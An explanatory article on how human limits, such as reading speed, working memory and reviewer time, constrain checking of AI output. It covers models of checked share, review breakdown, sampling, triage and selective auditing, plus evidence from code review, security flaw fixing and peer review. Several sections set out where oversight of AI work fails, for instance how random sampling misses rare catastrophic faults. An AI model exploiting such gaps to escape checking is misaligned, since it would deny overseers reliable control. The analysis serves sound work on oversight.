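# Human limits in keeping up with AI output and AI progress

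## What keeping pace with AI means

Keeping pace with artificial intelligence (AI) means being able to check what AI systems produce and keeping one's beliefs about their abilities accurate. Both have become harder because AI systems generate text, code, mathematical proofs and decisions faster than people can examine them, and a judgement of what they can do may be out of date within months. Keeping pace makes three separate demands on a person, and evidence about one often has little bearing on the others.

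A model is a trained program that takes in text or images and generates a response. It works in tokens, which are units of text usually a little shorter than a word. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, without a person directing each step. The same model can run in a chat window, where it replies once, or inside an agent. Journal du Net's *IA : OpenAI, Google et Anthropic déplacent la bataille sur la vitesse* (2026) explains that inside an agent, the model plans, acts, checks, corrects and starts again, and that every step sets off another call to the model.

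A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outside testers use to compare AI systems. Agents' Last Exam, for example, is a set of 122 multi-step professional assignments. Verification means finding out whether a piece of work is correct and fit for its purpose. A spreadsheet may add up correctly but be unfit for its purpose because it covers the wrong year.

As of December 2026, the leading public models include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. They write software, build valuation workbooks, draft legal documents and carry out scientific analyses, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* presents the Fable generation as suited to tasks that last for days. In mathematics, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath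 benchmark and had already helped to solve long-open problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Reliability is more uneven. On a benchmark of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score at the time on a test of factual recall, 54 on a scale from −100 to +100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz found that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, which is more a problem of suiting the user's needs than of correctness.

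### Volume, difficulty and belief

In its most familiar sense, keeping pace with AI means being able to check all the work it produces. A software engineer can be skilled enough to judge any single code change an AI system proposes and still fall behind, because the changes arrive faster than one person can review them. Martin Monperrus, a software engineering researcher, observes in an essay on what he calls the AI asymmetry problem that a competent developer writes a few hundred carefully considered lines a day, while a large language model generates as many in seconds.

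Difficulty is a separate problem from volume, and it arises when a person has to judge work that they could not have done themselves. Suppose a magazine editor with no training in mathematics receives a proof of roughly 1,000 words from an AI system. The editor can read it in about four minutes but cannot tell whether the third line follows from the second. A free afternoon would not change that, and neither would ten more editors with the same training.

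The remaining sense of keeping pace is having up-to-date beliefs about AI. A tax adviser may check every letter an AI tool drafts and catch the mistakes, yet still base their view of AI on a system from two years earlier. Decisions about training, hiring or regulation that rest on that old view are likely to go wrong. How often a view needs revising depends on what it is about. Xataka's *Google tuvo el mejor modelo de IA durante trece días* reported that Gemini 4 Carbon led the benchmarks for 13 days in autumn 2026 before Claude Fable 5.2 displaced it. On one composite index the two models scored 59 and 65. Someone who missed the change would have been wrong about which company led, but only slightly wrong about what the best models could do. Beliefs about AI capabilities go out of date more slowly, and researchers track these capabilities with other measures, such as the length of task an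 AI system can complete.

Distinguishing these senses matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Monperrus argues that review works only when producer and evaluator operate at similar speeds, and concludes that AI should check AI. That would deal with volume, but the editor would still have to decide whether to trust a second system's opinion of a proof they can't read. More or better reviewers also wouldn't update the tax adviser's understanding of the technology.

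### What people can read, hold in mind and decide

Psychologists have measured several human limits that affect checking, and reading speed is the most directly useful of these. Brysbaert's *How many words do we read per minute?* pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English at an average of 238 words per minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. Non-fiction is slower because its words are longer. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words per minute. Older adults and people reading English as a second language are slower.

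These numbers are lower than the 300 words per minute that textbooks long repeated. Part of the older evidence came from a test in which students read very easy 30-word paragraphs for under two minutes. On speed-reading, Brysbaert cites an earlier review's conclusion that nobody can read more than 1,000 words per minute without a severe loss of understanding. The average of 238 words per minute is for ordinary prose read for ordinary comprehension. It does not measure how fast people read program code or equations, or whether they would notice a mistake.

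Working memory, the small store of items that a person keeps in mind while thinking, sets a different kind of limit. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the limit at about seven chunks. A chunk is a group of items that a person has learned to treat as one, such as a familiar date. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Cowan drew on a wide range of data to argue for a limit of three to five chunks. He took Miller's seven to be a rough estimate and a rhetorical device.

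Cowan also warned that the limit is useful only if researchers state the conditions under which they observe it. He discusses the possibility that only the focus of attention has a fixed capacity, while other stores hold more and fade with time. The figure therefore counts items held at once, under conditions that stop people from rehearsing or regrouping them. It is not a rate, and it does not limit what an expert knows or what a reviewer can work through with notes. It affects verification indirectly. When the correctness of a program depends on eight interacting parts, a reviewer probably cannot hold all eight in mind and has to move back and forth between them, which takes time that a word count does not measure.

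The broadest estimate, and the most disputed, covers human behaviour as a whole. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put its information throughput at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in one answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question. Their worked case is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute, or two words per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the calculation runs:

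2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. Choosing one of 1,000 equally likely options takes about 10 bits.

Only differences that matter to the task count as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of a keyboard, where pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not. Zheng and Meister applied the same method to tasks that need little or no movement. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has roughly 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so the champion took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second. The rate was about 18 bits per second for memorising a shuffled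 deck of cards and about 5 for memorising binary digits.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits unconscious processes, such as those that control walking, and that including them could give a much higher rate. Sauerbrei still considered the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Checking a document is a conscious task, so the objection matters little here.

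A bigger difficulty is that the measurements vary widely. Zheng and Meister's table gives 28 to 45 bits per second for reading English, about three or four times their headline figure of 10. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) estimates a narrower ability, selecting and prioritising information, at 3 to 4 bits per second. Ten bits per second is best treated as an order of magnitude. It shows that human throughput is low, but it doesn't measure the quality of a judgement. Words per minute is the better unit for comparing people with AI output, because it measures the same thing for both.

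One part of this research does apply to people who run several agents. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between the senses and behaviour would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, and that almost nothing is known about why they cannot. A second agent roughly doubles the output, but the person supervising both still reads one text at a time.

### Output speed against reading speed

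One agent running GPT-6 Astra without pause produces text almost nine times as fast as an average adult reads it. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model's output speed as 46 tokens per second at its default setting and equates one million tokens with about 1,500 A4 pages. If a page holds 500 words, a token is about 0.75 of a word, and the model generates 46 × 0.75 × 60 = 2,070 words per minute. That is 8.7 times Brysbaert's average reading speed of 238 words per minute. A person running ten such agents, a number chosen only for illustration, would need 87 full-time readers to keep up.

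Other systems are faster. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists that model at 62 tokens per second. OpenAI has offered selected customers a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that generates up to 750 tokens per second, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026). Newer models have succeeded both GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 since these measurements.

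| System | Tokens per second | Words per minute | Readers for one agent | Readers for ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, default setting | 46 | 2,070 | 9 | 87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62 | 2,790 | 12 | 117 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 33,750 | 142 | 1,418 |

Reading speed changes the result only modestly. At 300 words per minute the ratio for GPT-6 Astra falls to about 7, and at 175 it rises to about 12. The bigger change is that the gap has reversed, because before AI people could read faster than others could write. An average reader can follow two expert typists copying at full speed, and could follow many more people who have to think about what they write.

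The calculation overstates the reading load because nobody needs to read every token. Models generate long stretches of intermediate reasoning before they answer. At its maximum setting, GPT-6 Astra takes about 200 seconds to start its answer, compared with about 3 seconds at its lowest. At 45 tokens per second, it could generate about 9,000 tokens of reasoning during that wait. Agents also pause while their tools run. Whether a person can keep up therefore depends on the share of output they have to read. One reader can just about keep up with one agent if that share is one token in nine, but with ten agents it has to fall to about one in 87.

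In another respect the calculation is too generous to the reader, because it assumes that anyone who has read a text has checked it. Brysbaert's review gives some evidence of how much slower careful reading is. The education researcher Ronald Carver put reading to learn at 200 words per minute and reading to memorise at 138, although Brysbaert doubts that these are separate modes of reading. Some old speed tests come closer to measuring verification, because students had to mark a word that spoiled the sense of a paragraph. On college-level texts they managed 212 words per minute in one test and between 130 and 154 in another. The psychologist Miles Tinker objected that the wrong words were too hard to notice in normal reading. That is a fair criticism of a reading test, but a checker has to find faults that are hard to notice.

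Those students needed only the page in front of them. A person verifying a report also has to open the sources it cites, redo its calculations and check whether it answers the original question. Monperrus estimates that a careful reader needs a few hours to evaluate one research paper. An 8,000-word paper takes 34 minutes to read at the average speed, so if "a few hours" means three, evaluating it takes about five times as long as reading it. At that rate, checking the output of a single GPT-6 Astra agent would take more than 40 people, compared with nine to read it.

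Checking a whole text by hand therefore takes at least as long as reading it. Checking can take less time if a computer does part of the work, for instance by running tests on a program, or if people examine only a sample.

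## How much output people can check

One person cannot read everything that a few agents write, so it matters how much limited checking can achieve. Checking capacity is how much work the available people can verify properly in a given time. The checked share is the fraction of all output that people or computers verify properly. Suppose agents write 100 reports a week and the only reviewer can verify 20 of them. Checking capacity is then 20 reports a week, and the checked share is 20%. If the agents write 200 reports the next week and the reviewer again verifies 20, the share falls to 10%.

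### The capacity argument

Some economists and software researchers argue that the checked share must keep shrinking. In its simplest form, the argument has three premises:

1. AI output grows with computing power.
2. The time that people can spend on checking does not.
3. Only people can check the work properly.

If all three hold and output grows without limit, the checked share tends to zero.

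The claim about output is clearly true of what AI systems could produce, because anyone with more processors can run more agents. It is less certain for the output that people need to check. A team that asks an agent for ten designs and uses one only has to verify that one. A company can also choose to run fewer agents than it could afford.

The time people have to check output is fixed in any given week, but it can grow over several years. Submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, grew about twelvefold between 2019 and 2026. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) found that reviews have nonetheless kept pace at about four per paper since 2021, partly because the conference began to require authors to review. Still, an organisation has to find and train each new reviewer, while it can double its agents by buying more computing power, so in the long run AI output can grow faster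 than people's capacity to check it.

The claim that only people can check AI output properly is the weakest of the three. A mechanical check is a test that a computer can run without human judgement, such as a software test or a proof checker. If an agent writes a program to put a million records in date order, a second program can confirm the order almost at once. It is harder to determine how much work can be checked this way.

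### A formula for the checked share

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the effect of mechanical checks with a formula that can be written as:

checked share = m + (1 − m) × min(1, V/κG)

Here m is the share of checking that a computer can do, V is human checking capacity, κ (kappa) is the human effort that each item requires, and G is the number of items. So κG is the total human workload, and V/κG is the fraction of it that people can get through. The "min" caps that fraction at 1 when capacity exceeds the workload.

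In Gan's example, computers do 20% of the checking (m = 0.2) and people have time for half of the rest. The checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the volume of output doubles, people have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the checked share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. The table extends the example to other values of m.

| Share of checking done by computer (m) | Original volume | Double | Ten times | Unlimited growth |
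|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 40% | 24% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 70% | 62% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 92.5% | 90.5% | 90% |

The checked share never falls below m, however much output grows, and it approaches zero only if computers can do none of the checking. When output is double its original volume, raising m from 0.2 to 0.6 increases the checked share from 40% to 70%, which more than makes up for the extra output.

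The gain could be larger, because this calculation assumes the human effort per item stays the same. If the new mechanical checks also halve that effort, people can check half of the items left to them instead of a quarter, and the share checked rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%.

Gan notes that the formula describes only capacity. It does not include how often unchecked output is wrong or which items people choose to check. Neither a falling checked share nor better AI therefore shows by itself whether harm is rising or falling. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. An agency that wrongly approved 40 of 1,000 applications would now wrongly approve 60 of 3,000. If the error rate instead fell to a quarter of its old level, the number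 would drop to 30.

### Does the checked share tend to zero?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, come to a bleaker conclusion than Gan. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can work with broad autonomy across many kinds of task. Their model compares two costs for every task. The cost of having an agent do the task falls as computing power grows. The cost of verifying the result depends on people:

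cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out how a piece of work turned out. It is milliseconds for a compile error and years for a venture capital investment. Experience is the verifier's practical knowledge, which lets them predict a result without waiting for it. A task is verifiable if checking it costs less than someone is willing to pay.

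As computing power grows without limit in this model, agents become the cheaper way to do every task. The verifiable share then settles at the fraction of tasks that people can afford to verify. That fraction could be small, but this step doesn't imply that it falls to zero.

Catalini and colleagues later argue, in prose, that the verifiable share must go to zero over time because agents' work grows like an industrial process while oversight grows only as fast as people do. This argument adds a limit on the total hours of checking, which the formal share does not include. The formal share counts types of task and prices the checking of each type separately. If people can afford to verify one contract of a certain type, all contracts of that type count as verifiable.

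A decline in human experience is the other route to zero, and this one does follow from the equations. People gain experience by doing real work or by practising in simulations, and they lose it at a steady rate. In the long run:

experience = (real work + simulated practice) / rate of loss

If agents take over all the real work and nobody pays for simulated practice, experience falls to zero and the cost to verify rises without limit. Catalini and colleagues call the loss of early-career work the "missing junior loop".

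The evidence for that loop is incomplete. Gan cites payroll data showing that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to other workers after late 2022. Gan's own test on US survey data found no such effect, although it could not measure hiring. Neither result measures whether people have become worse at checking. Gan's model also implies that any loss of senior reviewers would appear only after the affected juniors would have become senior themselves.

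*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) also argues that better technology need not erode useful skill. People and machines may catch different errors, in which case a better machine does not make human skill less valuable. Training can also replace the practice that routine work used to provide. The erosion result holds only if an extra unit of human skill removes fewer errors as the mechanical check becomes more precise. That is probably true when the person and the machine look for the same faults, but it need not be when a computer checks the arithmetic and a person checks whether the question made sense.

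Catalini and colleagues also define human verification narrowly. Once a check becomes measurable, such as a software test, they count it as execution instead. Human verification then covers only what resists mechanical checking, so it can shrink towards nothing while Gan's checked share stays high. They also give little credit to AI systems that check other AI systems, because maker and checker may share blind spots. The result of zero is therefore best read as a warning about what happens if nobody trains reviewers, pays for checking or builds independent checks. Catalini, Hui and Wu say the outcome is avoidable.

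### When review stops working

Both models treat checking as something that an organisation can have more or less of. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that review can instead break down at a certain point. They write the threshold as:

G > τH

G is the number of decisions that need approval in a given time, and H is the number that a reviewer can meaningfully verify in that time. τ is the factor by which G can exceed H before the reviewer has too little time per decision to understand any of them.

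Suppose a software engineer needs 30 minutes to review a change comfortably and at least 20 minutes to understand it at all. In an eight-hour day, H is 16 changes. At 20 minutes each, the engineer could review 24, so τ is 1.5. If agents submit 48 changes a day and the engineer divides the time equally, each change gets 10 minutes. The engineer still signs all 48 but understands none. This is nominal approval, meaning sign-off by a person who lacks the time, information or skill to detect a fault.

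The result depends on five conditions: output can exceed any fixed human capacity, a person must formally approve each decision, responsibility attaches to individual decisions, nobody is responsible for whole batches, and the organisation favours speed over depth. Romanchuk and Bondar limit the claim to decisions that are irreversible or have serious consequences if wrong, such as deploying software or making a payment. They give no measured value of τ and say that the argument requires only that it exists.

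The sudden breakdown also depends on how the reviewer divides the day among the changes, which can matter as much as the hours available. An engineer who gives 20 minutes each to half of the 48 changes and none to the rest understands 24. Nobody has understood the other 24, which is still a serious failure but far better than understanding none.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding automated tests makes the problem worse. Busy reviewers look at the test results instead of the code because the results are much quicker to check. Passing tests can show that a program builds and behaves as expected in the cases somebody thought to specify, but not that the tests are sufficient or that the program does what its users need. Fahn and Li, of the University of Hong Kong, likewise point to evidence that people scrutinise work less once an algorithm has checked it.

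Gan's formula helps show how much this objection matters. Suppose volume has doubled, m is 0.2 and the checked share is 40%. New tests then raise m to 0.6, and the reviewers stop checking. The checked share still rises to 60%, so by that measure the tests have helped. But people used to check a quarter of the work that needed human judgement, and now they check none of it. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on whether the serious errors are in that work or in the work the tests cover.

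### Estimating the error rate from a sample

An organisation that can check only a small part of its output can still estimate how often the output is wrong by having people verify a random sample of it.

If an AI agent approves 100,000 invoices a month and a person needs 15 minutes to verify each one, checking them all would take 25,000 hours. An auditor could instead check 400 at random in 100 hours. If 20 of those were wrong, the sample's error rate would be 5%, and the auditor could say with 95% confidence that between about 2,900 and 7,100 of the month's invoices were wrong.

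If the agent approves a million invoices the next month, the auditor can estimate the error rate from a sample of 400 with almost the same precision, even though the checked share has fallen from 0.4% to 0.04%. The precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of invoices, so a checked share close to zero does no harm when the goal is to estimate the error rate.

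In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions. They already knew which answers were correct (80.54% of them). They grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence, drew random samples from every group and repeated the sampling 5,000 times. With 200 checked answers, the accuracy estimate was typically off by about 2.5 percentage points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size. The typical error was 4.6 points when they took equal numbers from every group, because small groups used up too many of the checks.

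They also asked whether an AI judge could reduce the human work. People still have to check some items to learn how often the judge is wrong. Of 56 pairings of one model with another as its judge, only six needed fewer human checks than random sampling. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, yet using it would have taken four times as many human checks as random sampling. Most answers were right, so a judge that accepted nearly everything could score well without telling right answers from wrong ones.

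AI predictions can still help if people control how items are sampled for checking. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method in which a model predicts the result for every item and people audit a random sample to correct the predictions. Auditors can check suspicious items more often, as long as every item has a known chance of selection. An audited item that had a 1-in-100 chance of selection then represents 100 similar items. The estimate is unbiased even when the model's predictions are wrong, although poor predictions make it less precise.

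### Why sampling misses rare catastrophic faults

Checking a sample gives an estimate of the error rate but leaves the errors outside the sample uncorrected. That may be acceptable for common, minor errors, since a company can budget for them or improve the agent, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to rare errors that do great damage.

Suppose that ten of the 100,000 invoices would each send $1 million to a fraudster. A random sample of 400 has about a 4% chance of including at least one of them. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the auditor would have to check about 26,000 invoices, which would take 6,500 hours. If there were only one fraudulent invoice, the auditor would have to check 95,000 for the same chance of seeing it.

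Finding no fraud in a random sample gives little reassurance either. A standard rule of thumb is that if an event does not occur in n random checks, the upper limit of its true rate is 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 400 checks that is 0.75%, so as many as 750 of the 100,000 payments could be fraudulent.

If each ordinary error costs $100, the month's 5,000 ordinary errors cost $500,000, while the ten fraudulent payments cost $10 million. In 96 months out of 100, the auditor would get a good estimate of the ordinary errors but see no sign of the fraud, which causes 95% of the loss.

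### Sending attention to the likeliest and costliest errors

Triage means choosing which items to check carefully rather than picking them at random. In the invoice example, a fraudulent $1 million payment has to appear on a large invoice. If only 1,000 of the invoices are that large, checking those takes 250 hours and covers all ten fraudulent payments. This works because reviewers can see the size of the possible loss before they check. It would fail if a small invoice changed a supplier's bank details, redirecting later payments.

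When the danger is not so easy to see, a quick and imperfect screen can pick out items for careful checking. You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, derives a limit on how much this can help. It concerns searches in which only a few items are informative, meaning that a careful check of them would help to settle the question at hand:

information gained ≤ B × I × (p + 0.59 × √(JK/B))

A system screens K items with little effort and verifies B of them carefully. A fraction p of the items are informative, and I is the information gained from verifying one of these. J is the information, in bits, that the screen gives about whether an item is informative. The expression in the large brackets is the highest possible hit rate, which is the fraction of careful checks that land on an informative item.

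If 1% of 10,000 items are informative and there is time for 100 careful checks, choosing at random would find about one informative item. A very weak screen, with a J of 0.001 bits (a perfect screen would supply about 0.08), raises the limit on the hit rate to 0.01 + 0.59 × √0.1, or about 20%. The same 100 checks could then find up to about 20 informative items. The same bound applies to a search for faulty items.

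These are upper limits, and what a real screen achieves depends on how its scores are distributed. Screening four times as many items doubles the second term of the limit, but if the scores follow a bell curve, the actual gain is only about 15%, because the larger pool contains few items that stand out more than the best ones already found. The gain is much larger when the screen occasionally gives an item an extreme score. This analysis also assumes that nobody is trying to deceive the screen and that all careful checks take the same effort. Fraudsters break the first assumption by making their invoices look ordinary.

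*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which people review every AI decision whose confidence score is below a threshold and spot-check a small random fraction of the rest. The threshold rises sharply when a spot check finds an error, so people review more, and falls slightly when an error turns up among the decisions already due for review. Over time, the fraction of errors that escape review settles near a chosen target, even if the confidence scores are poor.

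If people only audit decisions at random, they have to review 90% of them to let no more than 10% of errors escape. In experiments, Gibbs and colleagues needed much less review and kept escaped errors close to the target. Two of their three methods slightly exceeded it on one test, which included prompts designed to fool automated judges.

The guarantee weakens when errors are rare. With a spot-check rate of 5% and a step size of 0.05 for moving the threshold, the escaped fraction stays within 40/n of the target, where n is the expected number of errors. For the 5,000 ordinary invoice errors, that is 0.8 percentage points. For ten catastrophic faults, 40/n is 4, which sets no limit because the escaped fraction cannot exceed 1. Gibbs and colleagues offer a guarantee for rare errors that instead caps escaped errors as a share of all decisions, but ten missed frauds in 100,000 invoices would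 easily satisfy a cap of 0.1%. Both guarantees also assume that the human auditor is always right.

### Moving checks upstream

People can also do much of their checking before the work begins, by defining what a correct result is. Fahn and Li report that effective software teams have responded to AI-generated code by putting their effort into specifications (precise descriptions of what the finished work must do), constraints and tests, instead of reviewing each line more carefully. Once a team has written good tests for a payment system, a computer can easily run them on thousands of changes.

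Automatic checks save the most effort on routine work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) separates the effort of checking a result from the effort of specifying what is wanted. For routine tasks with good automatic checks, human effort stays roughly constant as output grows. For new kinds of work, it still rises in proportion to output, even if the checks are perfect, because somebody has to decide what each new result should be. For example, a test can show that a pension calculator follows its rules, but a person still has to decide what those rules should be.

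Some work is also far easier to check than to produce. Finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given 200-digit number can be extremely hard, but a computer can multiply two proposed numbers instantly. Mathematical proofs written in a formal language such as Lean are similarly easy to check, because a small program can verify every step. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof.

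*Flow-by-Flow* argues that delegating checking only moves the problem, because somebody has to verify the checker, and the chain ends with a human reviewer whose capacity is limited. This is a strong objection to AI reviewers. Their good record on past work does not guarantee that they will judge the next item correctly, so people have to keep sampling their verdicts. The objection is much weaker for a proof checker, because people can examine that program once and then rely on it for any number of proofs.

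Checking is difficult when no mechanical check exists and the truth takes years to come out. Catalini and colleagues mention corporate strategy and thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before anyone could verify its long-term effects. Sampling does not help much in these cases because the auditor cannot tell whether a sampled item is correct. The remaining option is to limit the volume of output. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, reports advice that companies should expand automation only as fast as they can trust it. Catalini, Hui and Wu turn this into a rule that caps agents' work to keep the expected amount of unverified and misdirected output within a fixed risk budget. Under that rule, a company that halves the unverified share of its agents' work can double the amount of work it gives them.

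## Where AI output has outrun human review

If human checking limits what AI can add, the effect should appear first in fields where agents produce a great deal and organisations log every step of the work. Software development is one such field. Developers save their changes in batches called commits and group these into proposed changes called pull requests, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges them into the main program. The records are dated, so researchers can see where work piles up.

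### More code, slower reviews

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied such records from Jellyfish, which sells analytics on engineering teams. Their data cover 300 million work events and more than 700,000 employees at over 700 software companies from 2021 to March 2026, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. They dated each company's adoption of AI from direct measures of use and from activity on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, they used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at companies that have just adopted a tool with the change over the same period at companies that have not.

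Chen and Stratton separated AI assistants, which complete code that a person is mostly writing, from agents, which write and submit code on their own. The table gives the results for agents. The review times in days are from TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*.

| Measure | Change after companies adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Commits | +20% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
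| Average time from submitting a pull request to merging it | +49% (7.03 to 10.48 days) |
| Share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes | nearly doubled |
| Comments per pull request | +35% |
| Share of employees who review code | +14% |
| Completed tasks and features | no statistically significant change |

Completed work here means closed entries in planning software such as Jira, where teams record single tasks and whole features. Chen and Stratton found no change in the size or complexity of these entries, which suggests that teams were not closing the same number while putting more work into each. They also found no significant change in total employment.

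The delay grew by more than the volume did, which is normal for a queue. If total staff stayed the same, 23% more pull requests shared among 14% more reviewers means about 8% more per reviewer. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average delay is proportional to 1/(1 − u), where u is the fraction of the time that reviewers are busy. If reviewers were busy 80% of the time, 8% more work would raise that to 86.4% and increase the delay by 47%. Real code review is messier, since reviewers also write code and can put a review off, but a small increase in load can slow a team down a lot when it is already close to its limit.

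Longer delays also leave more work unfinished at any moment. A company that received 100 pull requests a day and merged each after 7.03 days would have about 700 open at once. With 123 a day and a delay of 10.48 days, it would have about 1,290, or 83% more.

Reading time was only part of the constraint. Reviewers also sent back nearly twice as large a share of pull requests, and each had to be corrected and reviewed again. Either the agents' code was worse, or reviewers became stricter with code that no colleague had written by hand. Either way, repairs took up some of the time the agents had saved. By March 2026, 80% of the companies used some form of AI review, but agents left only 23% of the review comments, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026).

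### Did slow review hold the software back?

Chen and Stratton conclude that code review has become the bottleneck and that companies need to invest in it. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* quotes a senior engineer from their study who said that speeding up coding only moves the bottleneck. Chen and Stratton's figures clearly show that reviews slowed down, but they are weaker evidence that slow reviews are why companies didn't finish more software.

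Other explanations fit the same data. An earlier version of the study, which covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, also found no significant rise in features shipped. Commenting on that version, Jellyfish suggested that many teams spend more time deciding what to build than writing it, and that some companies use AI for maintenance and old bugs instead of new features. A company in either position wouldn't complete more features even if its reviewers had unlimited time.

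The finding of "no significant change" in completed work is compatible with a modest increase that the data could not separate from noise. By the end of the period, 95% of the companies had adopted agents, which left few others to compare them with, and many companies were still learning how to use them. Chen and Stratton expect the bottleneck to ease if AI code improves enough to need less manual review, though their data did not yet show this. Developers' own impressions are not reliable enough to settle the question, because developers in a trial described by Time thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

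In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed a large sample of GitHub developers and matched those who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. Commits rose by 180%, but projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. The gain shrank at each step towards the user, but some of it remained, unlike in the Harvard study. The two studies measured different things. A release on GitHub may be one person's small project, while a closed feature at a company has usually involved several people.

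Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to human work that AI cannot replace. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can take the place of the other, and zero would mean not at all. A standard production formula with that value and equal weights shows how strict a limit it implies:

output = (½ × A<sup>−3</sup> + ½ × H<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

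A is AI effort and H is human effort, both starting at 1. If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even if A grows without limit, output rises by at most 26%. This maximum depends heavily on the weights, which are equal here only for illustration. If human effort had a weight of one tenth, output could rise by up to 115%.

The human effort in this formula includes design, testing and marketing as well as review. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate increase in new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage. Faster review would not have increased that usage. The study also looked at agents when they were still new. According to Quartz (2026), it covered three generations of tools, and the code that developers submitted for review had already risen by 40% with autocomplete and by 140% once they added chat assistants.

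### Security flaws: finding, confirming and fixing

AI has sped up finding security flaws in software much more than fixing them. To deal with a flaw, someone has to find suspicious code, confirm that an attacker could exploit it, and then write, test and release a fix. The last step usually falls to the program's maintainers, who are often unpaid in open-source projects.

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of security flaws that its AI models have found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 entries marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% of these flaws were marked as fixed.

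That percentage probably understates how many flaws maintainers will eventually fix, because they have had little time to act on recent reports and the record can omit fixes already made. Counting reports also gives every flaw equal weight, though twenty trivial flaws may matter less than one that lets a stranger take over a server. The count would be more informative if it showed how long flaws of each severity had gone unfixed and how many reports the maintainers had rejected as false alarms.

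More reviewers would not clear a backlog of flaws that have been confirmed but not fixed. Suppose AI systems flag 1,000 possible flaws a week in a group of projects, specialists can confirm 200 and maintainers can fix 50. The backlog then grows by 150 a week. If the projects double the number of specialists, maintainers still fix only 50 flaws a week, and the backlog grows by 350. The extra checking is still useful because maintainers can choose the worst flaws from a longer list.

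AI can also write the patches, which would save the maintainers some work, but they would still have to review each one to make sure it fixes the flaw without breaking something else. A delay does more harm here than it does for a new feature, because attackers can use similar AI tools to find the same flaws before anyone fixes them.

### Papers and peer review

Scientific conferences depend on volunteer reviewers and cannot hire more when the number of papers jumps. Scott reports in *AI Can Create Faster Than You Can Review* that ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, received 23,918 submissions in 2026 and accepted 6,352, roughly double the previous year. If every submission gets four reviews and each takes three hours, the reviewing takes about 287,000 hours, or a year's work for about 160 full-time people. AI is only one cause of the growth, since machine learning has also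 attracted many more researchers.

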